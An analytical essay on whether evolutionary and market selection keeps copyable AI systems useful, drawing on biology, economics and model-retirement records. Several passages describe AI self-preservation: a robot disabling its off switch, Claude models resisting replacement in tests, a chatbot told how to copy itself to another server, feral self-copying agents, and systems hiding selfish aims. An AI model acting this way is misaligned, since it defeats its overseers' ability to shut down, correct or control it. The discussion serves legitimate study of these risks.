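# Whether selection keeps AI systems useful to their operators once they can be copied or run without human choice

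## What selection means for AI systems that can be copied

Almost every AI system in use today runs because a person or organisation, its operator, chose to run it and pays for it. The operator might be a bank with a chatbot on its website or a student with an agent that books train tickets. Operators switch off systems that are not worth the money and order more of the ones that are, so it seems that the systems that last will be useful ones. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos put this in evolutionary terms in 2015, writing that a system which didn't do what people want would be "severely unfit and soon die out". *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes the line as a description of what happens while humans control which systems get onto the market.

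The inference that selection keeps AI systems useful to their operators assumes that a person decides each time whether to copy or run a system. But software can also copy, modify and restart software. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the systems that last will still be useful when no person is choosing.

The inference also combines two claims, that being useful to an operator is sufficient for an AI system to persist and that it is necessary. Evidence against one may not count against the other. If a company goes bankrupt and its excellent translation system disappears with it, that is evidence against the sufficiency claim, but it doesn't show that a useless system can persist. If a chatbot keeps running on a website that nobody visits, because the employee who set it up has left and the monthly payment still goes through, that is evidence against the necessity claim, but it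 doesn't make useful systems elsewhere any less likely to persist. The inference is reassuring mainly because of the necessity claim, since only that claim rules out AI systems that serve nobody.

Both claims could be true in a world full of AI systems that are good for their operators and bad for everyone else. An agent that writes convincing scam emails, for example, is very useful to the scammer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of an army that selects its AI systems for lethality. Humans would fully control which of those systems get copied, and the systems would still be dangerous. Hendrycks (2023) makes a related point about companies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so a firm with few scruples may well get more out of it.

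### What there is to copy

Copying an AI system can mean several things. The most basic is copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly. People do this on a large scale on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of 1.86 million models there to trace which ones came from which. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes, or versions trained further on new data. The rest were quantizations, versions with less precise numbers that run on cheaper machines. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own. A lineage is a system together with the copies and modified copies that descend from it.

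To book a train ticket, a model needs a scaffold as well as its weights. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and code that turn the model into an agent able to act over time. It is mostly text and small programs, so it is easier to move than the weights, and an operator can attach the same scaffold to a different model. Copying a whole agent means copying the scaffold and either copying the weights too or connecting the copied scaffold to the same model over the internet.

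The loosest case is a persona, a character with a name, a manner of speaking and some remembered facts. A model takes on a persona when it receives the right text, so someone who pastes an old conversation into another company's model may get something recognisably like the old character without copying any weights. Hendrycks takes a broader view, in which some inheritance takes place even when developers train a new model from scratch, because they reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked last time.

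A stored AI system does nothing and takes up only disk space, which is cheap. A running one needs processors and electricity for as long as it runs, and an account with money in it if it calls a commercial model. An operator who shuts an agent down but keeps the files can start it again a year later, so being switched off is closer to dormancy than to death. The necessity claim is hardly worth defending for stored systems, because plenty of useless files survive for years when deleting them is more trouble than keeping them. It is more interesting for running systems, because somebody has to pay to keep them running. The Hugging Face figures are counts of stored models, so a large family there may not be run much.

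### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection is the process by which some variants in a population last longer or leave more copies than others because of their traits. The usual statement of when it happens comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
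2. Differential fitness. The different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. For AI systems, fitness can stand for the expected number of copies that a variant contributes to the next period, counting its own survival.
3. Heredity. Parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations.

Nothing in the list is specific to living things. Lewontin noted that he had specified no mechanism of inheritance, and that individuals need not compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster.

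Suppose a shop runs twenty AI agents to answer customers' emails. They all use the same weights, but each has its own instruction file. At the end of each month, a script deletes the five agents with the lowest customer ratings and creates five new ones by copying the instruction files of the top five, with a few random edits.

There is variation here as long as the files differ. If they were all identical, the script could go on copying them forever and nothing would change. This is a real possibility with software because digital copying makes so few mistakes. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they multiply but do not vary. Variation among AI copies has to come mostly from sources other than copying errors, such as fine-tuning, edits to the prompts, or the memories that agents accumulate as they work.

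The agents differ in fitness if their ratings depend on their instructions. If the ratings depend only on which customers wrote in that month, the script deletes the unlucky agents, and any change that follows is drift, biologists' term for change due to chance.

The heredity condition is met because each new agent starts with most of its parent's file. It would fail if the shop wrote every replacement file from scratch, or if the random edits left little of the parent's file. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random. He also corrected Lewontin's wording, which requires fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting who reproduces.

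Actual models seem to pass the test of comparative resemblance, at least in their descriptive data. Laufer and colleagues compared the data that Hugging Face keeps for each model (its licence, languages, task and so on) and found that models from the same family were more alike than random pairs. Two fine-tunes of one parent also tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which is odd by biological standards. Laufer and colleagues explain this by arguing that changes happen fast and mostly in the same directions. Licences become more permissive, multilingual models give way to English-only ones, and documentation gets shorter. But these findings are based only on labels and documentation. If a developer copies the parent's tags, the two models will look alike on this measure whatever has happened to the weights, so we can't tell from this data whether behaviour is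 inherited in the same way.

An AI model can also descend from more than one other model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives every model except the original exactly one parent, which works for repeated fine-tuning. But people also merge models, and developers borrow ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix in this way.

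Even when all three conditions hold, the population does not always change. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the wealthy have more children and wealth is heritable, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The two tendencies can cancel exactly, leaving average wealth unchanged. The same could happen in the shop if customers preferred short replies but the random edits tended to make the agents wordier.

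### Sorting and cumulative selection

Suppose the shop removes the copying step from its script and keeps the deletions. After three months, five of the twenty agents are left. Their average rating is higher than the original average, but no agent has improved. This is sorting, which only removes existing variants.

(The word has a wider use in biology. Vrba and Gould, in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, apply it to any difference in birth and death rates, whatever the cause, and treat selection as one possible cause of it.)

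In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) compares the process to pouring beads through a stack of increasingly fine sieves. The finest sieve alone would give the same result, even though the sorting looks gradual. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which nobody reproduces and one type dies of disease faster than another. He concludes, with some hesitation about where to draw the line, that such culling is part of natural selection but does not count as natural selection on its own.

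Cumulative selection needs a steady supply of new variants, and each round has to start from what the last one kept. Arthur illustrates the difference this makes with an example from Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 wheels that each show a letter of the alphabet. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to spell a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the job takes about ten minutes. Even a billion people with a billion random tries each could expect to find a phrase of only about twelve letters. Evolution has no target phrase, so the lock only shows how long it takes to arrive at something improbable.

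Whether AI systems are only sorted, or also copied and modified, affects how much anyone can learn from the systems that exist now. An operator who tries a hundred models and keeps three is sorting them, so every trait of the survivors was already present among the hundred. When systems are repeatedly copied, modified and selected, traits that nobody designed can build up. Switching off unwanted systems is, by itself, only sorting, so from the fact that people do it we can infer which systems disappear but not what new ones will be like.

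Sorting still matters because, as Toman and Flegr (2017) argue in *Stability-based sorting*, it acts on everything that can last or fail to last, even without copying or inheritance. They hold that it normally cannot produce complex adaptations, but that it can accumulate traits that are a handicap in the short term if those traits help their owners last. For example, an AI system that is never copied may outlast a better one because it is wired so deeply into a company's payroll that nobody dares to remove it.

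Arthur goes further and argues that selection does not require a population. On his account, a single entity can undergo cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and changes come slowly enough to preserve earlier gains. He counts neural network training as an instance, which seems a stretch because the training procedure calculates which way to adjust the weights, and chance enters mainly through the choice of examples. His conditions better fit an agent that runs for months and keeps rewriting its own notes. If some notes tend to survive the rewriting and others do not, the agent could change in a direction nobody chose, without ever copying itself.

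### Who decides on each copy

Under Lewontin's conditions, selection can come from a person, such as a dog breeder, or from the environment, such as a drought. Godfrey-Smith considers the line between natural and artificial selection unimportant for biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree but insist that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They draw the line at domestication, where humans control who reproduces. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment without human control. Boudry notes the similarity in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

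Human choice comes in degrees. At one end, a person approves every copy, as when a company releases a new model after months of testing or a hobbyist uploads a fine-tune to Hugging Face.

Often, though, a person sets a rule and software does the copying. A cloud service may start extra copies of a chatbot whenever traffic rises, and the shop's monthly script also works this way. The person can change the rule, but nobody looks at the individual copies, and the rule may measure something slightly different from what the person cares about.

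In other cases, a person starts a system and then leaves it alone. For example, someone might rent a server for a trading agent, pay for a year in advance and lose interest. The agent then keeps running without anyone deciding that it should.

Copying can also happen without anyone authorising it. Computer viruses already spread this way, and an AI agent would too if it copied itself onto machines without their owners' knowledge. Boudry and Friederich call such a system feral, after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, and add that it would evolve only if there were also a source of variation.

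Unattended copying is copying or continued running that no person decides on case by case. It covers everything here except the copies that a person approves individually, so it is much more ordinary than the word "feral" suggests. When the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, announced the paper by Müller and colleagues, it warned that AI agents may soon meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. By Lewontin's minimal standard, the shop's script already meets them, under a rule that its owner can rewrite in an afternoon. An agent spreading over other people's machines has no such owner, and it has no operator in the usual sense, because the people who pay for the electricity never chose to deploy it. If such an agent lasts, the necessity claim is false.

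## The economic case that usefulness decides which systems last

Most AI systems do have an operator, and the operator gets a bill for as long as the system runs. The economic case for expecting useful systems to last starts from that bill:

1. Running a model costs money. It takes processors and electricity, or fees to a company that has them.
2. Somebody has to pay. This may be the operator, the operator's customers or an investor.
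3. Payers stop when the system doesn't serve them. A shop that spends $300 a month on an email agent and saves $500 of staff time will keep it. If the agent saves only $100, the shop will sooner or later cancel.
4. Revenue pays for successors. A developer whose model sells well has the money to train another one, and a reason to keep what customers liked.

Selection can be cumulative because of the reinvestment, so useful traits should build up from one generation of models to the next. Without it, payers would only be choosing among existing systems.

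Economists have debated a similar idea, the market selection hypothesis, since the middle of the twentieth century. It holds that competition removes firms that make bad decisions, so the firms that remain behave roughly as if they had made good ones. The debate is relevant to AI agents because they, like firms, differ from one another, can fail, and can copy what works.

### Firms that succeed without knowing why

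Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, thought that economists could predict a good deal about firms without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit, because firms that make money survive and firms that lose money disappear, however their managers reason. Economics textbooks of the 1940s assumed that firms do whatever makes the most profit, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do this. Alchian agreed with the critics. When a manager can't foresee results, each option has a range of possible outcomes. If one option has the higher average profit and another is less risky, the goal of maximising profit doesn't settle which to take.

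He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't know where the petrol is. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, without any traveller changing route.

Alchian applied the idea to wages. If wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, even if every businessman says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Similarly, if the price of processors doubled, AI operators who happened to use small models would be more likely to stay in business, and the average model in use would get smaller even if no operator compared prices.

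The best-known use of the argument is Friedman's (1953) defence of the assumption that firms maximise their returns. He thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions was a poor test of this assumption. Whatever drives a firm's decisions, he argued, the firm will gain resources and expand if those decisions happen to maximise its returns. Otherwise it will shrink, unless someone puts in money from outside. That exception matters for AI because investors fund developers in the hope of later profits, so a model can run at a loss in the meantime.

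In 1962 the economist Gary Becker went further and argued that demand would fall as prices rise, as textbooks predict, even if people chose at random, because their budgets would still be limited. Suppose each shopper has $100 and spends a random amount of it on bread, with every amount equally likely. Shoppers would buy 50 loaves on average at $1 a loaf, and 25 at $2.

Limited budgets lead to useful AI systems only if the people paying notice what they are getting. Becker's argument appears to support the economic case because it suggests that even careless operators will limit the systems they run, but a budget limits only how much they can buy. Shoppers who chose at random would spend as much on stale bread as on fresh, and careless operators would likewise run as many useless agents as useful ones at the same price.

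### How good the survivors have to be

Readers often take Alchian to have shown that surviving firms are close to the best possible. According to Econlib, an economics website, he thought the survivors were firms whose managers came close to maximising profits, by luck or by design. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) says that useful predictions are possible even though firms can't maximise profits, because markets "adopt" the best-fitting firms. But *One analogy can hide another* (2009) points out that evolutionary economists, who tend to be suspicious of maximisation, also claim Alchian as an ancestor.

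Alchian was more cautious in his 1950 paper than its defenders have been. A firm needs positive profits to survive, and it gets them by doing better than its actual competitors, so "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits". He also warned that economists might be going too far if they argued that firms would converge on the best possible action. He compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. So this argument could show at most that the surviving AI systems are more profitable than the alternatives that somebody tried.

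Businesses that last may also have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. The game takes no skill, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a dozen or so, if heirs took over from the original players. Alchian concluded that we can infer nothing from a business's long life until we know how many businesses started.

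Laufer and colleagues recorded 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. If people abandoned half of the remaining models at random each year, about 1,800 would still be in use after ten years, and it would be easy to find reasons why those models deserved to last.

### What selection needs in order to work

The economist Sidney Winter raised several objections to the market selection hypothesis in 1964, and he and Richard Nelson later built a theory around them in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). One problem is that selection can't spread a decision that a firm makes only once. If a bakery sets the right price by chance this year and picks another at random next year, its growth doesn't make right prices more common. Nelson and Winter therefore focused on routines, a firm's lasting habits, and gave them the role that genes have in biology. Selection also works only if profitable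 firms expand, so a bakery with excellent routines won't displace its competitors if its owner prefers to keep one shop.

AI systems are easier than bakeries to copy accurately and to expand. Weights and instruction files stay the same until somebody changes them, so a copy will usually behave much like the original. A developer with enough processors can start thousands of copies of a popular model without training new staff.

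Winter's worry about changing conditions is more serious for AI. A firm that would do best in the long run may go bankrupt first, and in a market that keeps changing, the long run may never arrive. Alchian had seen part of this problem. When conditions shift, a firm can't compare this year's result with last year's, so it learns only whether it has survived. An operator who tests an agent for six months may well find that the competing models have changed twice by then.

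In papers published in 1992 and 2006, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked the narrower question of when markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. In a simple version, two people, Anna and Ben, bet against each other on the weather every week. It rains in half the weeks. Anna thinks the chance of rain is 50% and Ben thinks it is 70%, and each divides all their money between rain and no rain in those proportions. Each rainy week multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each dry week multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. A rainy week and a dry week together raise the ratio by 19%, so over a year with 26 of each it grows about 93-fold.

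Now suppose Anna spends a tenth of her money every week and Ben spends nothing. One rainy and one dry week then multiply the ratio of Anna's money to Ben's by 0.81 × 1.19, or about 0.96. Ben eventually ends up with nearly all the money, although he is still wrong about the weather.

In Blume and Easley's general results, if people are equally patient and can trade on every event that matters to them, then under some technical conditions those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. If some people are more patient, or some markets don't exist, people with mistaken beliefs can survive and sometimes drive out the others. Equal patience and a full set of markets both look doubtful for AI. A developer with rich investors can sell a mediocre model at a loss for longer than a poorly funded developer can sell a good one. There is also no market for much of what an agent does to third parties,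 so an operator's profits don't reflect it.

### Productive, profitable and popular

Even where selection works well, it may not select for usefulness. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied American factories that make nearly identical goods, such as concrete, white bread and ice. It used separate figures for quantities and prices, while most earlier research had only revenue figures.

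This matters because efficient factories tend to charge less. Suppose two ice plants employ ten people each. One makes 100 tonnes a day and sells them at $50 a tonne, for $5,000. The other makes 80 tonnes and sells them at $70 a tonne, for $5,600. The second plant is more productive when judged by revenue, although it makes less ice with the same number of people.

Foster and colleagues found that earlier studies had confused technical efficiency with demand in this way, and so had underestimated how much each affects survival. The larger effect of efficiency partly supports the economic case, but demand mattered more. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones and charged lower prices, yet they had far fewer customers.

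An AI model can therefore do more per dollar than its competitors and still lose to one that people already know. Customers can also choose products because they look useful.

Customers may also find it hard to switch. Syverson (2004) points out that ice is much the same everywhere but expensive to transport, so an efficient plant can't take customers from an inefficient one in another town. Switching AI models involves no transport costs, but customers bear the expense of checking that everything still works. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. A business with hundreds of carefully adjusted prompts may decide that a slightly better model isn't worth the trouble.

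In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur described how the better product can lose for good. Some products become more valuable as more people use them, because users can find more add-ons, advice and people who know how they work. If early customers happen to favour one product, later customers may choose it too, even if they would otherwise have preferred the other, and the market becomes locked in to it.

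Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between agents A and B, each of which is worth more to them the more users it already has. Half of the customers prefer A, by as much as six extra users would be worth to them. The other half prefer B, but only by three. It would be better overall if everyone used A. But once A leads by four users, customers who prefer B choose A as well, and once B leads by seven, customers who prefer A choose B. Until then, each new customer moves the lead up or down by one at random. The chance that B reaches a lead of seven before A reaches a lead of four is 4/11, so the market locks in to the less useful agent more than a third of the time.

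### How developers retire models

Most operators of commercial AI models rent them, and the developer can withdraw a model even if an operator is happy with it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar list. The table shows the lifespans of some well-known models, measured from each version's date to the end of ordinary access through the developer's API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

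| Model | Date of version | End of access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
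| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

The newer models were retired sooner after release, several of Anthropic's almost exactly a year after. That looks more like a schedule than a response to falling sales. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models.

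This test is harsher than the one Alchian described for firms. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of processors and an old model that earns $3 for every $2 it costs to run. If a new model would earn $5 on the same processors, the developer has a good reason to retire the old one, even though it is profitable and its customers want to keep it.

Falling demand is one reason companies retire models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites "declining usage" for a group of older models that the company began retiring in 2025. For another group, in April 2026, it gives reliability and making it easier for developers to choose the right model as the reasons.

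Replacements don't last long either. In November 2025 OpenAI advised users of one version of GPT-4o to move to a version of GPT-5.1, then shut that version down in July 2026. Its recommended replacement for GPT-5 was GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. The main GPT-5.1 models were gone from the ChatGPT app by 11 March 2026, about four months after their release, but stayed in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

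With turnover this fast, customers are unlikely to be locked in to particular models. They may be locked in to developers, since OpenAI uses its list to direct customers from one of its models to another. Arthur's argument would then apply to companies, and a locked-in product's customers would move to its successors.

Customers who have trained their own version of a model are in a worse position, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. An insurer's model fine-tuned to sort claims will disappear when OpenAI retires the base, even if it does the job perfectly. Usage also affects who can make new variants, since in July 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

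Customers sometimes bring a model back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal from ChatGPT, set for 13 February, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is still a lot of people, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

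*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of these users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI said that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Alchian thought that imitation does in an economy what heredity does in biology. OpenAI's response is a fair example, because it withdrew the model but tried to keep what people had liked about it.

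### What happens to retired weights

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model that sees significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Anthropic calls it a low-cost step, which is consistent with storing a model costing less than running it.

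Usefulness is only one of Anthropic's reasons for preserving old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old ones with new ones. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models might have preferences that matter morally. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models also behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that treating old models more gently will reduce this risk. If that hope contributed to the decision to preserve them, a tendency to resist shutdown has helped preserve the models that have it, even though no customer wanted it.

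A model can keep running after its developer retires it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model may still be available there after it has left Anthropic's own service. OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. The economic case predicts this, since a customer who values a model enough can pay to keep it running.

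In a stranger case, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many people inside and outside the company were fond of the model's character. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays because it had asked for a way to share its thoughts.

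It isn't obvious whether this counts as usefulness. If "useful" means whatever the payer is willing to pay for, then Claude 3 Opus is useful, and so is every other system that anyone knowingly pays for. The necessity claim would then be almost true by definition, and we would learn very little from it about the surviving systems. If "useful" means that the system does a job for its operator, the claim is more informative, but systems kept out of affection or moral caution are exceptions to it.

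### What the economic case supports

The claim that usefulness is enough to make any particular system last is weak. Useful systems disappear because a developer needs the processors or retires the base model they are built on. They can also lose to competitors that have more patient investors or started earlier. Usefulness does improve a system's chances, and that could matter a great deal over several generations.

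The claim that usefulness is necessary is better supported, at least for running systems. Somebody has to pay to run them, and a payer who checks the bill and gets nothing in return will probably cancel. But this shows only that a running system needs money, which may come from an investor who expects profits that never arrive, or from a company that hasn't checked its subscriptions for a year.

Every step of the argument also assumes that whoever pays for the system can stop paying, and that the system stops running when they do. Both are usually true of a model on a developer's own servers, but neither is true of an agent that earns enough to rent its own server, or of a copy on a machine whose owner doesn't know it is there.

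## The case from domesticated animals

Domestication provides thousands of years of evidence about what happens when people choose which animals reproduce. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in much the same position as dogs and cattle. The economic case explains why people choose between systems. Boudry and Friederich ask how those choices affect the systems' character, especially whether they could make the systems selfish.

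Here, a selfish AI system is one whose goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. Such a system would try to keep running after it stopped being useful, which would threaten the necessity claim.

### Intelligence and the drive to survive

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made an earlier argument that AI systems have no reason to be selfish. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, they described intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, without specifying the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems don't have this history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

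Zador and LeCun pointed out that some very intelligent animals show little interest in dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans mostly live alone. In both species, the males fight over access to females. These examples are decent evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Because both species have a drive to survive, the examples are no evidence that intelligence can come without that drive.

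The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that a system can have a reason to survive without having an instinct for it, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot gets one point for delivering coffee and has a 5% chance of being switched off on the way. If disabling the switch loses it no points, the robot can expect 0.95 points by leaving the switch alone and a full point by disabling it, so a robot that maximises expected points will disable it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any goal.

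In an online discussion of the article, LeCun replied that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without adding safeguards to its objective. In the coffee example, a penalty of more than 0.05 points for touching the switch would be enough. Russell answered that Facebook had itself given a very powerful system the wrong objective, choosing posts to maximize clicks, and later had to change that objective.

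Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence out of their paper because it doesn't depend on selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls it weak and speculative. He points out that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that programs that beat any grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones. He thinks a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed in or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

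Chess programs are an easy case, though, because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, they have no conception of what they are or how they interact with the world. Boudry and Friederich also report that many people expect developers to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful.

Boudry's two options leave out the possibility that language models pick up the behaviour from their training text, which was written by people who want to live. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it a company email which said that it was about to be shut down and explained how it might copy itself to a new server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded from the story that AI systems "want to survive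 like we do". Boudry thinks that models in such tests are only continuing a story in the way such stories usually go. He may well be right, but if a model did copy itself to another server, the copy would run there whatever had led the model to make it.

### Dogs and their breeders

Unlike Zador and LeCun, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems undergo selection, at least by Lewontin's minimal standard, but they deny that this is enough to make the systems selfish. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and aggressive dogs leave fewer puppies because people kill them or don't let them breed. Under this selection, most dogs have become meek and obedient. Where breeders wanted aggression instead, as with fighting dogs, the dogs became aggressive.

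An animal in the wild that tries hard to stay alive and find food will usually leave more offspring, whatever its other traits, while an animal in a kennel reproduces only if the breeder likes it. Boudry and Friederich therefore put so much weight on who controls reproduction. They object that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then expects the results of selection in the wild.

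They think the source of new variants matters much less. A dog breeder waits for a useful mutation and an engineer can design a change, but in both cases a person decides which variants to keep.

Boudry and Friederich explain a cocker spaniel's floppy ears by people's liking for them. Biologists sometimes describe genes as selfish, and in that sense one could also say that the spaniel's genes produce floppy ears to trick people into breeding more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich consider this way of talking harmless but pointless, because it adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a popular chatbot may spread because people enjoy talking to it, without having any goal of its own.

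Boudry's 2025 summary of Boudry and Friederich names designers, programmers, consumers and regulators as the breeders of AI systems. If a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, the company that made it will hurry to change it. The paper's own example is the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. People decided what to develop and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

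The people who select AI systems want different things, but Boudry argued against Müller and colleagues in 2026 that this doesn't make their selection blind. Nobody centrally planned medieval crops or dog breeds either. Thousands of breeders made their own choices, often without much thought, and dogs developed in many directions. Boudry added that variety among the people selecting AI systems makes it less likely that one selfish type of AI will take over.

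In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Domingos wrote that systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" would multiply, generation after generation, until they took over from the rest.

How long this takes depends on how often systems are copied. Suppose one system in a thousand is slightly more useful than the others, and so leaves 5% more copies than each of them in every round. Its copies will make up half of the population after about 142 rounds. That takes less than five months if an operator replaces its agents' instruction files every day, but about 142 years if a developer releases one new model a year.

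Small advantages can therefore explain how prompts and scaffolds improve, but probably not how the major models have improved so far, because those models change in large steps that engineers plan. Boudry and Friederich make a similar observation and conclude that AI development is a less typical case of Darwinian evolution than animal breeding is.

Breeding has also changed animals less than one might expect. Boudry admits that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite sometimes, and sheep and pigs still struggle at the slaughterhouse. He would like AI developers to do better. His model is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends parts of itself to diners. He thinks an AI system should likewise not object when people switch it off.

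If Zador and LeCun are right, selecting for usefulness should be easier with AI than with animals. Wolves already had a survival instinct when people began to breed them, and breeders have had to work against it ever since. AI systems have no ancestors with such an instinct. The closest equivalent is their training text, which is full of people and fictional machines that don't want to die.

### Traits that no breeder wanted

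Some breeders want dangerous animals. Boudry and Friederich compare an army that selects its AI systems for lethality with people who breed dogs such as the American Bully XL, which can be dangerous even to their owners. Zador and LeCun also thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, but expected the weapons to remain under human command. Boudry argues that even hostile states have no use for a robot that might turn on its makers.

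Breeders also produce traits they did not intend. Charles Darwin distinguished between methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite aim, and unconscious selection, in which people breed from their best animals without meaning to change the breed. He gave the example of two flocks of Leicester sheep, which Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess had bred from the same stock for more than fifty years without crossing them with other sheep. Neither man wanted a new variety, but the two flocks came to look like different breeds.

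Darwin added that breeders can select only what they can see, and that selection for one trait tends to change others. The same seems to happen with AI. According to Boudry, the pressure to make AI systems obedient and helpful has also made them annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. When Google tried to make its image generator inoffensive, the generator produced images of ethnically diverse Vikings.

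Google could correct the Viking images because the fault was easy to see. Breeders can't select against a fault they can't see, and a system that already had selfish aims might hide them on purpose. Boudry and Friederich accept this possibility but point out that it assumes the selfishness that the evolutionary argument is supposed to explain.

Biologists also disagree about how much of domestication people controlled. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, cite an estimate that 76–83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. They argue that even useful traits often arose without anyone selecting for them. Large grains, for example, give farmers bigger harvests, but archaeological measurements suggest that they evolved because seedlings competed in the fields. Chickens descend from red junglefowl that came to human settlements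 when people started to grow dry rice, and people only started eating them more than 500 years later.

Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, also thinks the usual definitions focus too much on human intentions and too little on unconscious selection. But he still defines domestication in terms of control: one species controls the fitness of another to get resources or services from it, which some insects also do.

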